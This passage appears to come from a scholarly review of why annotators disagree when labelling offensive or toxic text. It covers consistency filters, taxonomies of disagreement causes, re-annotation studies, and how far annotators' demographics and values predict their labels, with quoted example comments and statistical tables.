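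Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, tried to measure each annotator's consistency from labels she had already given. They showed a language model, Mistral-7B, ten comments with her labels and had it predict her labels for the rest. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model finds the offensive items without flagging harmless ones. If the score fell below a cut-off, they classed the annotator as inconsistent and removed her. In principle, an annotator with a rare but coherent view passes because her labels follow a pattern.

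With a cut-off of 0.45, the method removed about 30% of annotators from one dataset of toxic comments and 45% from another. Dutta and colleagues then used the same language model to predict the majority labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Its predictions were better after this filter than after CrowdTruth, an agreement-based filter that grew out of Aroyo and Welty's work. For Democrats, F1 was 0.70 with this filter and 0.67 with CrowdTruth in the first dataset, and 0.62 and 0.45 in the second. Some improvement was to be expected, since the filter had removed the annotators whose labels that model predicted least well.

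The two filters mostly rejected different annotators. When Dutta and colleagues compared the lists, the overlap (the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was between 0.16 and 0.40. Two randomly chosen halves of a pool would have an overlap of 0.33. Lists produced with different language models overlapped more, at 0.60 to 0.68.

Some rejected annotators do look careless. One labelled "Can't wait to see you guys" offensive and a crude sexual comment harmless. Dutta and colleagues present another as inconsistent because she labelled two comments differently although both said that the government should stay out of abortion. But the comment she found offensive also called the protests ridiculous, and the one she accepted insulted the religious right, so a committed supporter of the protests could sincerely have given both labels. Dutta and colleagues concede that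 their method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from real inconsistency. It is also unreliable for annotators with few labels. Comments in the first dataset came in sets of 20, so someone who labelled a single set is judged on ten predictions.

### Why the 0.5% figure doesn't generalise

Sandri and colleagues' 0.5% figure for careless labelling comes from workers who had already passed a check based on hidden test tweets. A worker who clicked at random on ten batches had about a 17% chance of reaching the required 70% on those tweets, but one who clicked at random on a single batch had an even chance. Someone who always clicked "not offensive" would have correctly labelled every test tweet that the linguists considered harmless.

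The filter may also have caught some honest workers. Leonardelli and colleagues exchanged emails with workers they had blocked for contradicting the linguists, and let several continue after clarifying the task. The filter may therefore have reduced disagreement caused by misunderstandings as well as by spam.

There is good evidence that even the closest of the surviving votes contained some information about the tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on 900 tweets with 3 to 2 votes, then retrained it with random labels in place of the majority labels. F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.51. This doesn't show how many individual votes were careless.

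Sandri and colleagues' coder could also recognise only obvious mistakes. She found 10 among 1,056 votes of 4 to 1. If she had caught every slip that turned a unanimous vote into a 4 to 1 vote, then, given how common each kind of vote is in the dataset, workers would have mislabelled clear tweets only about once in 750 labels. That would be remarkably careful work for people paid about $6 an hour. If they had slipped once in 40 labels, slips would account for nearly a fifth of the 4 to 1 votes.

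The coder could easily have missed many labelling mistakes. She first looked for something divisive in each tweet, and tweets about elections and protests usually contain it. When a worker misclicks on "He is another nut case", the result looks just like sincere disagreement, so a coder who has only the tweet and the votes will attribute it to Personal bias.

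## Whether the cause of a disagreement can be read off the text

A linguist who codes a tweet as "Personal bias" is inferring why annotators she has never met disagreed, using only the tweet and their five votes. Most of the lists of causes that other researchers have drawn up rely on similar inferences. The lists agree fairly well on the broad categories, but they often differ over where a particular tweet belongs, and that choice can determine which cause appears most common.

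### The main taxonomies

The oldest of these taxonomies, in *Analyzing Disagreements* (Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier, 2008), is also the simplest. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021), "context" as a cause of disagreement refers to the annotator's state of mind at the time, not the conversation around a post. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey that covers images as well as language, gives a longer list of causes.

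Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, made their taxonomy for a different task, in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) covers online toxicity. The most recent list is in Xu and Jurgens' survey.

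| Taxonomy | Causes | How the researchers built it | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beigman Klebanov and colleagues | Slip of attention; genuine disagreement | Nine people marked metaphors in newspaper articles | Asked seven of them again weeks later |
| Basile and colleagues | Individual differences; features of the text; the annotator's state at the time | Argument from earlier studies | No coding of items |
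| Uma and colleagues | Errors and interface faults; annotation scheme; ambiguity; item difficulty; subjectivity | Review of earlier studies and six datasets | Examples and error counts from existing datasets |
| Jiang and de Marneffe | Uncertain sentence meaning; vague guidelines; annotator behaviour (10 subtypes) | Read 510 disputed sentence pairs | Compared their reading with 100 labels per pair for 450 of the pairs |
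| Sandri and colleagues | Sloppy annotation; ambiguity; missing information; subjectivity (13 subtypes) | Earlier lists, then reading of tweets | A second linguist coded 200 tweets |
| Zhang and colleagues | Differences between annotators; problems in the comment; unclear task; randomness | Literature search that began from Uma and colleagues' list | No coding of items |
| Xu and Jurgens | Data, task and annotator factors, some systematic and some random | Survey of more than 110 papers | No coding of items |

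Only Beigman Klebanov and colleagues went back to the annotators.

Similar categories in two taxonomies can cover different causes. Sandri and colleagues suggest that their Subjectivity category roughly matches Jiang and de Marneffe's "annotator behaviour", but Subjectivity is about identity and beliefs, while annotator behaviour covers two reading habits unrelated to either. One is overlooking a small detail that a second sentence adds when judging whether it follows from the first. For example, the first sentence might give the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the second might attribute the same figure to a report. Most people will accept that the second follows, although the first mentions no report.

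Taxonomies also classify missing context differently. Sandri and colleagues treat it as a gap in the text, while Zhang and colleagues file it under unclear task descriptions, because whoever set the task chose not to show the conversation. Both are reasonable, but a researcher counting causes would attribute disagreement over the same tweets to the text under the first scheme and to the dataset's builders under the second.

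Subjectivity is the fifth heading in Uma and colleagues' taxonomy, although Xu and Jurgens write that the taxonomy omits it. Uma and colleagues include it "only for completeness", since none of their six datasets has disagreements of that kind.

### Where a friendly swear word belongs

Three of five annotators called "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" offensive. The writer is enthusiastic and insults nobody, so the three were probably reacting to the swear word.

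Under Sandri and colleagues' guidelines, the linguist could label the tweet Swearing (a form of Subjectivity), Personal bias because the topic is divisive, or No context because "this" refers to something outside the tweet. The linguist would have to pick one as the main cause.

Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy includes annotators who scan for curse words and mark a comment toxic without reading it properly. They class this as a working pattern, a way of getting through the task quickly. One of their examples is "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud.", which a toxicity model wrongly flagged. An annotator who skims could make the same mistake, and might change her mind on a second look. But Zhang and colleagues add that some people consider such words toxic wherever they appear, and they list sensitivity to profanity again under differences in belief. The same vote could therefore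 be filed under haste or belief, and nothing in the tweet shows which applies.

Uma and colleagues' headings offer further explanations for the disagreement. The dataset's definition of offensive language requires an insult, so the tweet isn't offensive and the three annotators in the majority made an error. If the instructions left people unsure whether swearing that isn't aimed at anyone counts, the annotation scheme is at fault. If the annotators understood the rule but followed their own views anyway, the cause is subjectivity.

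Jiang and de Marneffe designed their scheme for pairs of sentences, so it fits less easily, but they would probably start with the word itself, which here means something like "stuff". Basile and colleagues would say that the person, the text or the moment could be responsible. Beigman Klebanov and colleagues would ask the annotators again before naming a cause. Xu and Jurgens allow for all of these explanations and point out that they interact, since a text can be clear under one formulation of the task and ambiguous under another.

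### How much the ranking depends on swearing

Swearing is the second-largest subtype in the test portion of Sandri and colleagues' data, with 427 of 1,755 tweets, so its place in the taxonomy matters a lot. The table shows the counts for the test portion under three arrangements.

| How to count Swearing | Subjectivity | Ambiguity and Missing information | Reading shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Subjectivity (published) | 1,197 (68.2%) | 558 (31.8%) | – |
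| As a property of the text | 770 (43.9%) | 985 (56.1%) | – |
| As a habit of scanning for swear words | 770 (43.9%) | 558 (31.8%) | 427 (24.3%) |

If swearing is counted as a property of the text, the text becomes the leading cause of disagreement. Adding the swearing tweets to Ambiguity alone would bring it to 781, 11 more than Subjectivity. The third arrangement keeps Subjectivity in first place but treats a quarter of the disagreements as closer to careless reading, which would weaken the case for preserving them as diverse opinions.

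None of the three counts is the correct one. The fact that the coder finds swearing in the text isn't enough reason to assign it to the text, because she also finds "clown" and "liar" there, and these are grounds for Personal bias. Moving everything visible in the words out of Subjectivity would leave that category empty.

A swear word divides annotators only if some of them mind it and others don't. The disagreement would disappear if the word were removed or if everyone who minds swearing left the pool. It depends on both the text and the annotators, so it makes no sense to ask which of them is the cause. The same is true of quotations. According to Zhang and colleagues, some annotators hold that a comment quoting toxic speech is toxic whatever the writer thinks of the quoted words, and others don't. These annotators can interpret the comment identically, so Sandri and colleagues' Ambiguity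 heading would misdescribe their disagreement.

### An expected cause and an observed one

The more serious objection is that the votes don't confirm personal bias as a cause. The linguist inferred it from divisive topics and evaluative words, so the category records what a well-informed reader would expect to cause disagreement. This lends weight to Xu and Jurgens' observation that the taxonomy infers annotators' identity from the text.

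Some causes leave traces that a coder can find. Uma and colleagues describe a project in which annotators decided whether phrases in a story referred to something new or something already mentioned. Software had picked out the phrases, and in a sentence about a little girl it highlighted "most of all by her grandmother", which no one could label sensibly. Most of the disagreement in the sample they checked came from faults like this. In another corpus for a similar task, researchers attributed 25% of disagreements to annotators' mistakes, 31% to ambiguity and 43% to limits of the interface and the scheme. They could recognise a mistake because there was usually a right answer to compare it with, but a coder can't find an annotator's political opinion in the text of a tweet.

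#### What the agreement between coders means

The two linguists who independently coded 200 tweets reached a kappa of 0.591. If that figure refers to the four main categories, and both linguists used them in roughly the published proportions, they agreed on about 79% of the tweets. If it refers to the subtypes, they agreed on about 69%. So they gave different causes for between a fifth and a third of the tweets before discussing them. This level of agreement is decent for a task of this kind, but too low to be confident about the cause of a particular disagreement.

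A higher kappa wouldn't show that the cause of a disagreement can be identified from the text, because kappa measures only how consistently two people apply the guidelines, and they can agree on a cause and both be wrong.

#### The missing comparison

The linguist coded only tweets that had divided annotators. To learn whether divisive topics and evaluative words explain the disagreement, we would need to know how often they occur in the roughly 4,500 tweets on which all five annotators agreed. If two thirds of those also qualified as Subjectivity, the category would not explain why annotators disagree. A linguist could check this with fairly little work by coding a mix of unanimous and divided tweets without seeing the votes.

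The published counts allow a weaker test. If subjective content drives disagreement, we might expect it to be more common in the closer 3 to 2 votes than in the 4 to 1 votes. Its share is almost the same in both. This doesn't refute the taxonomy, since every cause might produce both kinds of vote in the same ratio. But we would also see this pattern if the codes described what the tweets are about and had little to do with how people voted.

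Some of the splits may also be largely accidental. Jiang and de Marneffe worked with sentence pairs on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed. Other researchers had since collected 100 new labels for each of 450 of these pairs. On the pair about the hospital beds, the first five annotators had split 3 to 2, but 97 of the 100 new annotators chose the same label. Another pair that began at 3 to 2 stayed close, at 45 to 52 with 3 votes for the remaining label. The new annotators had gone through several rounds of screening and training, so some of the extra agreement may be due to better work. Still, a coder with only the first five votes would have looked for a source of disagreement in both pairs, even though the new annotators hardly disagreed about the first.

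Jiang and de Marneffe caution that "it is hard to say for certain what annotators have in mind", even where the patterns seem robust.

#### What text-based codes are good for

Coding the text has practical advantages over the stricter methods. One trained linguist coded 2,574 tweets, and anyone with the guidelines can repeat the coding or apply it to new material, as Lee and colleagues did with hate speech from five countries. It also works when the annotators are anonymous and can no longer be reached, as is usually the case. Xu and Jurgens note that only a few of the datasets with individual votes include information about who cast them.

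The codes can be useful even if they are wrong about annotators' motives. A dataset builder who finds many tweets coded No context can show annotators the thread, and one who finds many coded Swearing can add a sentence on swearing to the guidelines. The builder could also code the tweets before paying for any labels.

This defence works if the codes are descriptions of the text. The label "Contains an evaluative word or a divisive topic" would fit the 729 tweets under Personal bias, and a second coder could check it. The existing name implies more than this label does, and it makes the headline figure of 66% more striking. Under the weaker label, the figure means that two thirds of the disputed tweets have features that people might be expected to disagree about because of their opinions or sensitivities.

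### Asking the annotators again

Beigman Klebanov and colleagues tested their distinction on nine people who had marked metaphors in 151 British newspaper articles about Europe, such as a "European train" that thunders forward. The articles had 2,364 paragraphs, and even the most common type of metaphor appeared in only 4% of them. Annotators marked the paragraphs where they saw a metaphor and left the rest blank, so a blank could mean either "no metaphor" or "didn't notice".

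The team first set aside marks that could be accidental. They imagined nine annotators who mark paragraphs at random, each as often as a real annotator did, and calculated that four or more would mark the same paragraph less than 0.03% of the time. They treated marks as deliberate only where at least four people had marked the same thing, which left 238 of the 715 marked cases.

Four to eight weeks after the original work, seven of the annotators reviewed every case that anyone had marked, plus some randomly chosen ones, and accepted or rejected each.

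| | At least four had marked it | Fewer had marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by people who had not marked it before | 91% | 41% |
| Rejected by people who had marked it before | 4% | 23% |

In the first column, nine in ten of the apparent dissenters changed their minds when someone pointed out the metaphor. The team concludes that most had simply missed it. The annotators accepted only 6% of the random cases, so they weren't agreeing with everything. But they may still have been swayed by a plausible suggestion, and the experiment can't distinguish that from having missed the metaphor.

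The method carries over to offensive language, but the 91% figure doesn't. Someone searching for rare metaphors can easily miss one, whereas an annotator who must label every tweet has to at least look at each one. If a dissenter abandons her label when she sees it again, she probably didn't hold it firmly. If she defends it, it wasn't a slip, but we still don't know whether she was defending an opinion, an interpretation of the tweet or a reading of the instructions.

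#### Annotators who explain their own disagreements

The *ToxiREX* project asked annotators to sort their disagreements by cause. Three annotators first described what each Reddit comment implied, including whom it was about, what kind of claim it made and whether the claim was negative. Each then compared their answers with the others', corrected their own mistakes and put each remaining difference into a category. Votes and discussion settled the final categories.

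The five categories are *error*, *orthogonal* (the answers differ but are all correct), *conditional* (the disagreement follows from an earlier one), *subjective* (each annotator recognises the other perspectives as valid) and *disjunct* (everything else). The table leaves out conditional cases, as the published percentages do. When several categories applied to a comment, the table counts the one furthest down.

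| Result | Kind of claim | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the start | 38% | 4% |
| Error | 11% | 6% |
| Orthogonal | 23% | 32% |
| Subjective | 15% | 36% |
| Disjunct | 13% | 22% |

For a third of the comments where annotators seemed to disagree about the whole implication, several descriptions turned out to be correct. No outside coder could have discovered this from the labels, because it depends on the annotators accepting each other's answers as correct. The error rate is also far above the 0.5% that Sandri and colleagues found, although describing an implication is more complicated than clicking "offensive" and leaves more room for mistakes.

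*ToxiREX*, however, uses "subjective" differently, usually to mean that annotators interpreted the comment differently. For example, one annotator read a comment about the rioters at the US Capitol as an attack on far-right supporters of Donald Trump, while another read it as an attack on the Republican Party. Sandri and colleagues would more likely call this Ambiguity, so the shares of disagreements that the two projects attribute to subjectivity aren't comparable.

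The exercise also covered only 47 of 499 English comments. The annotators had already agreed that each of the 47 had a toxic implication, so it didn't cover disagreements about whether a comment is toxic. Annotators who meet to discuss their differences may also call a colleague's answer valid out of politeness when they think it is wrong.

In another part of the project, annotators who had called a comment toxic also answered whether it was toxic *only* because of inappropriate words such as slurs or name-calling. A "yes" for the Black Lives Matter tweet would be much better evidence that the annotator applied the label because of swearing than the presence of a swear word. The question takes one extra click, but agreement on the answers was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.29 for English comments whose toxicity the annotators agreed on.

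### Written explanations

Annotators can also explain their labels as they assign them. The best-developed work of this kind concerns inference between sentences. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs. The dataset includes 1,933 explanations for the labels and four judgments of whether each explanation is valid, 7,732 in total. A label with no valid explanation is a likely error, but a disagreement is legitimate if both labels have valid explanations.

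Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, classified these explanations, and those in a second dataset called LiveNLI, with LiTEx, a taxonomy of eight types of reasoning. One type is based on something the first sentence doesn't mention, another on general knowledge about the world. Two coders independently classified 100 explanations from each dataset and reached kappas of 0.79 for VariErr and 0.83 for LiveNLI, well above the 0.591 for causes read off tweets. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that a reason is easier to classify when someone has written it down.

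Hong and colleagues treat labelling as two steps. The annotator first works out how the sentences are related and then chooses a label for that relation. Annotators can disagree at either step. In one of their examples, two annotators read the sentences the same way, reasoning that the first doesn't mention what the second states, but one chooses "neutral" and the other chooses "contradiction".

Across the data, labels are a poor guide to annotators' reasoning. Hong and colleagues checked how often two annotators gave the same type of explanation, depending on how a group of four had voted.

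| Votes among four annotators | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 76% | 62% |
| 3 to 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 2 to 2 | 56% | 60% |
| Three different labels | 50% | 54% |

In LiveNLI, annotators who split evenly gave the same type of reason almost as often as annotators who agreed completely. Annotators also favoured different kinds of reasoning. One relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of her explanations, and another in 16%.

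For offensive language, the two steps would be working out what a tweet means and deciding whether that meaning is offensive. If two annotators both write "swearing, but not at anyone" but choose opposite labels, the text was clear to both and something else must have caused the disagreement. Annotators' explanations could therefore test the view that unclear text causes disagreement.

Annotators' explanations would do less to separate differences of opinion from differing ideas of the task. An annotator who writes "It's rude" may be applying a personal standard or guessing at the rules. People also don't always know or admit why they chose a label. An annotator who lets an insult pass because she dislikes its target is more likely to call it fair criticism than to admit the dislike. Hong and colleagues present the two-step account as a working assumption, and annotators may think of an explanation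 only after choosing the label.

### Repeating the label and changing one thing at a time

Repeated labels don't depend on annotators' honesty, because they record what annotators do. Abercrombie and colleagues showed that they can be used to measure how much of a disagreement comes from stable differences between people. But they can't be used to identify those differences, because a lasting dislike of swearing, a lasting misreading of the guidelines and a habit of always clicking the same button all look the same in the labels.

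Researchers can get closer to the cause of a disagreement with an experiment that changes one suspected cause, keeps everything else the same and measures whether disagreement falls. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in their definitions, separating disagreement that shrinks when annotators receive more context, expertise or time from the intrinsic disagreement that remains. The experiments with threads and with detailed guidelines fit this pattern.

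In an image-labelling example from Uma and colleagues, annotators assigned photographs to one of eight categories, including "street", "inside city" and "tall building", which can all describe the same picture. The majority label matched the official one 77% of the time, and 95% of the time after the eight categories were merged into three that overlap less. Fewer options make any task easier, so overlap may not explain the whole improvement, but the confusion was concentrated in pairs of overlapping categories.

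The same could be done with the Black Lives Matter tweet. One group of annotators could see the original, another a version with "stuff" in place of the swear word, a third a version without the hashtag, and a fourth a version with both changes. Suppose the following shares of annotators call each version offensive (the numbers are invented).

| | With hashtag | Without hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| "shit" | 40% | 10% |
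| "stuff" | 10% | 5% |

Two annotators drawn at random disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share in the table. This gives 48% for the original and 18% for either version with one change. Removing either the swear word or the hashtag therefore eliminates 62.5% of the disagreement. The two effects add up to 125%, but removing both eliminates only about 80%. In such a case there is no fact about which is the main cause, because each matters mostly when the other is present. A coder who has to enter one cause first must choose arbitrarily. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, so Sandri and colleagues' linguist was probably often in this position.

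Experiments show what divides annotators on average, so they can't prove that a particular dissenting vote was sincere. Experimenters also can't manipulate every suspected cause. They can delete a hashtag but can't change an annotator's politics, so to test whether politics affects labels, they have to compare annotators whose politics are on record.

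## Whether annotators' identities and beliefs explain their labels

Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias without knowing who the annotators were. Other researchers have asked annotators about their identities and beliefs. If personal bias causes most disagreement, the answers should help predict labels. They do, but much less than one would expect from the 66% figure.

"Bias" can mean several things, which makes labels harder to explain. Suppose an annotator labels the tweet "He is another nut case" as not offensive. People in her demographic group may generally accept such insults, she may personally have an unusually high tolerance for rude language, or she may object to most insults but dislike this particular man. Her label would be the same in each case, but a group norm would also show up in the labels of similar people, and a personal tolerance would show up in her labels for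 other tweets. A reaction to this one man might not show up anywhere else.

### A model of a single rating

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, separate these possibilities with a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that each annotator rates many items and each item has many annotators. In a simplified version, the rating that annotator *j* gives to item *i* is

y_ij = β₀ + β₁T_i + β₂A_j + β₃(T_i × A_j) + u_i + v_j + e_ij

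| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The overall starting point for ratings |
| β₁T_i | The effect of a feature of the text, such as how many slurs it contains |
| β₂A_j | The effect of a recorded trait of the annotator, such as age |
| β₃(T_i × A_j) | The interaction, or how far the trait changes the effect of the text feature |
| u_i | A random intercept for the item: how much higher or lower people rate it than its recorded features predict |
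| v_j | A random intercept for the annotator: how much higher or lower she rates everything than her recorded traits predict |
| e_ij | Whatever is left, including her reaction to this one item and any slip |

A group norm belongs in β₂, a general personal standard in v_j, and a reaction to one post in e_ij.

Sandri and colleagues guess that Trump's and Biden's supporters were lenient towards attacks on the other side. Although the interaction term is the least obvious, that guess depends on it. In an invented example, the following shares of each camp call an insult offensive.

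| | Insult to Trump | Insult to Biden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Trump supporters | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The two camps have the same average, so β₂ is zero and a comparison of averages would show no effect of politics. But two annotators from an evenly mixed pool disagree about each insult 50% of the time, compared with 42% for two from the same camp.

The model also shows which terms can explain disagreement. Take two annotators, *j* and *k*, who rate the same item. Subtracting one rating from the other gives

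y_ij − y_ik = (β₂ + β₃T_i)(A_j − A_k) + (v_j − v_k) + (e_ij − e_ik)

The terms β₁T_i and u_i cancel because they are the same for both people, so a slur that raises everyone's rating equally causes no disagreement.

### Studies that find a link

The strongest links come from posts that express a political view. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five that were prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English, and five with swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The participants then answered questions about their attitudes. The table gives the correlation between each attitude and participants' average offensiveness ratings for each kind of post. A dash means the paper reported no significant link.

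| Participant's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Conservatives were more lenient than liberals towards the anti-Black posts and stricter towards the swearing. Averaging over all the posts would hide much of this interaction between politics and the kind of text.

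Demographic differences were smaller. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. Sap and colleagues had expected the two groups to differ over the posts in African American English, but found no significant difference.

A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variance in those five-post averages. The share for a single rating must be lower, because averaging smooths out a person's reactions to particular posts. If ratings of any two posts correlated at 0.3, racist beliefs would account for about 12% of the variance in single ratings. The questionnaire also overlaps with the posts. It measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one post reads "Where is white history month?" The result shows that people are less likely to take offence at a view they share,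 which is narrower than a general effect of personality or background.

In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 annotators rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post, which is closer to how researchers build a dataset. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the link with conservative politics was no longer significant for those posts. Conservatives did, however, rate posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

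#### Pools of annotators with a shared identity

If annotators' group membership affects their labels, the effect should be largest when the text is about their group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers chose a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

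The pools gave very similar ratings overall. The odds of rating a comment as more toxic were about 4% higher for LGBTQ annotators than for the control pool, and African American annotators did not differ significantly from it. The largest gap was over threats, where the odds were 40% higher for African American annotators. If the control pool saw a threat in 5% of comments, the African American pool would see one in about 7%.

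Pools whose ratings differed little overall could still differ a lot on particular comments. For about 12% of comments, the average toxicity ratings of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of comments on which the pools' averages were the same. Goyal and colleagues take this as support for recruiting specialised pools.

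Chance might also explain this pattern. Averages of five ratings vary more from one pool to another when a comment is controversial, and comments about race and sexuality are more controversial than most. Two random pools might therefore also have disagreed about them most often, but Goyal and colleagues didn't compare random pools. They had also selected the annotators who scored highest on a screening test about what counts as toxic, which may have removed some real differences between the groups.

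#### Countries and moral values

Lee and colleagues compared the majority labels of annotators from five countries. On average, two countries' majority labels matched on 78.8% of posts. Agreement was highest between Australia and Britain, at 83.7%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74.0%. As a baseline, they repeatedly drew two random groups of five votes from the 25 on each post, ignoring nationality. The majority labels of these groups matched about 81% of the time.

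Annotators grouped by country disagreed on about 21% of posts, and random groups disagreed on about 19%. The difference is too large to be chance, but roughly nine tenths of the disagreement between countries would have arisen between random groups too. This somewhat understates the effect of nationality, because the random groups mixed nationalities. But the annotators from Singapore, whose labels differed most from the rest, were the only ones recruited through Tictag, a local platform, so some of the gap may come from the platform.

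Davani, Díaz and colleagues, in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, reached a similar result on a larger scale. They had 4,309 people in 21 countries each rate 40 social media comments, and each comment received ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and lowest in East Asia and Oceania (both 0.80). Most pairs of regions differed significantly, and the differences remained when participants received a short definition of extremely offensive language. But region accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country for 2.9%, while differences between individuals accounted for 39.5%.

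To help explain the individual differences, the team gave participants a questionnaire about moral values. People who valued "care" more, meaning avoiding emotional and physical harm to others, found more comments offensive. Someone who scored one point above their country's average for care, on a five-point scale, gave ratings 0.14 points higher. "Purity", which means avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination, had a smaller effect of 0.05 points.

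Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on individuals' own values and not on the norms of their countries, but the evidence for this comparison is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, larger than the individual effect, but it was too uncertain to be significant because there were only 21 countries. The evidence is clearer that care explains only a small part of the 39.5%, since a difference of 0.14 is about a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

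*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) also reports that age and personality were related to how 170 people judged hate speech. The survey used one hateful post and one harmless one, so it can't show whether people were applying a lasting personal standard or reacting to that particular hateful post.

### How much of the disagreement recorded traits explain

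Annotators' identities and beliefs can be linked to their labels and still explain little of the variation in them. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much of the variance in ratings is explained by persona variables, their term for everything a dataset records about its annotators, such as age, politics, attitudes and media habits. For each of ten datasets, they fitted a model with these variables and a random intercept for each text.

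The traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. When Hu and Collier applied the same kind of analysis to how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, the traits explained 72%. The questionnaires can therefore predict some human choices very well.

The published shares are fractions of a total that includes variance between texts. That variance can't explain why two people disagree about the same text, so the last column of the table is the traits' share divided by only the variance that the text doesn't explain.

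| Dataset | Traits | Text | Unexplained | Traits' share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study by Sap and colleagues | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
| Toxic comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
| Offensive Reddit comments (POPQUORN) | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4% |
| Social bias in posts (SBIC) | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% | 11% |
| Toxicity, volunteers from 87 countries | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% | 3% |

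Even on this more generous measure, recorded traits leave at least 86% of the disagreement unexplained.

The first row of the table uses Sap and colleagues' own data, yet it seems hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.51. One reason is that the correlation comes from hand-picked posts and averaged ratings. Another is that Hu and Collier left interactions out of their model, so it estimates a single effect of politics across all posts. If conservatives are lenient towards racist posts and strict towards swearing, the two tendencies partly cancel out. Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline for this kind of reason, and the true share is probably higher than the table suggests. They also point out that the datasets don't record everything relevant. Personality and lived experience could account for some of the remaining variation.

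### Why a group predicts its members poorly

Two groups of annotators can differ reliably even when group membership barely helps predict an individual's label. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would call a certain comment toxic. Researchers with enough annotators would detect the difference, but guessing each annotator's label from their gender would be right only 55% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Two people drawn from an evenly mixed pool would disagree 50% of the time, and two women would still disagree 49.5% of the time.

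The ecological fallacy is the mistake of reading a group's average as a fact about each member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict individual labels. Using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, they trained a language model with a separate output for each annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group that adjusted the predictions for all the group's members together.

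To check whether any improvement came from the demographic information, they also built a version that assigned annotators to groups at random. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

Neither difference was significant, and the same was true of groups based on age, education and sexual orientation.

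This doesn't prove that groups are uninformative. The model had already learned from about 22 labels per annotator, and those labels may have provided all the information that the annotator's gender would. A fairer test would use annotators whose labels the model has never seen.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran that test by training the language model Llama 3 on five datasets, including one on offensiveness, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that let the model learn that annotator's habits.

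For annotators the model had seen in training, demographics improved the predictions slightly, but ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no real difference. For annotators the model had not seen, demographics gave no meaningful improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues traced the apparent benefit for familiar annotators to people with a unique combination of traits. If only one annotator is, for example, a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model learns about her rather than about Hispanic women.

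The 2025 experiment also addresses part of the objection to Hu and Collier. A language model can learn interactions between a text and an annotator's traits without anyone specifying them in advance, but the model in this experiment learned nothing useful for new annotators. However, it had no information about politics or moral values, the traits with the strongest links to labels in the other studies.

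### Which effects survive in the full model

Maurer and colleagues fitted the multilevel model to four English datasets, with up to 19 annotator characteristics and more than 300 measures of the text, from the number of slurs to the length of words. The model also included interactions between pairs of annotator characteristics and between those characteristics and the text.

With so many candidates, some would look important by chance. The team therefore used a horseshoe prior, which pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero and leaves strong ones mostly alone. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability under the model, excluded zero.

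| Dataset | Annotators | Items | Annotator characteristics that survived alone | Other surviving effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 262 | 1,500 | None | 5 text features, 2 interactions |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | 3,556 | None | 11 text features, 4 interactions |
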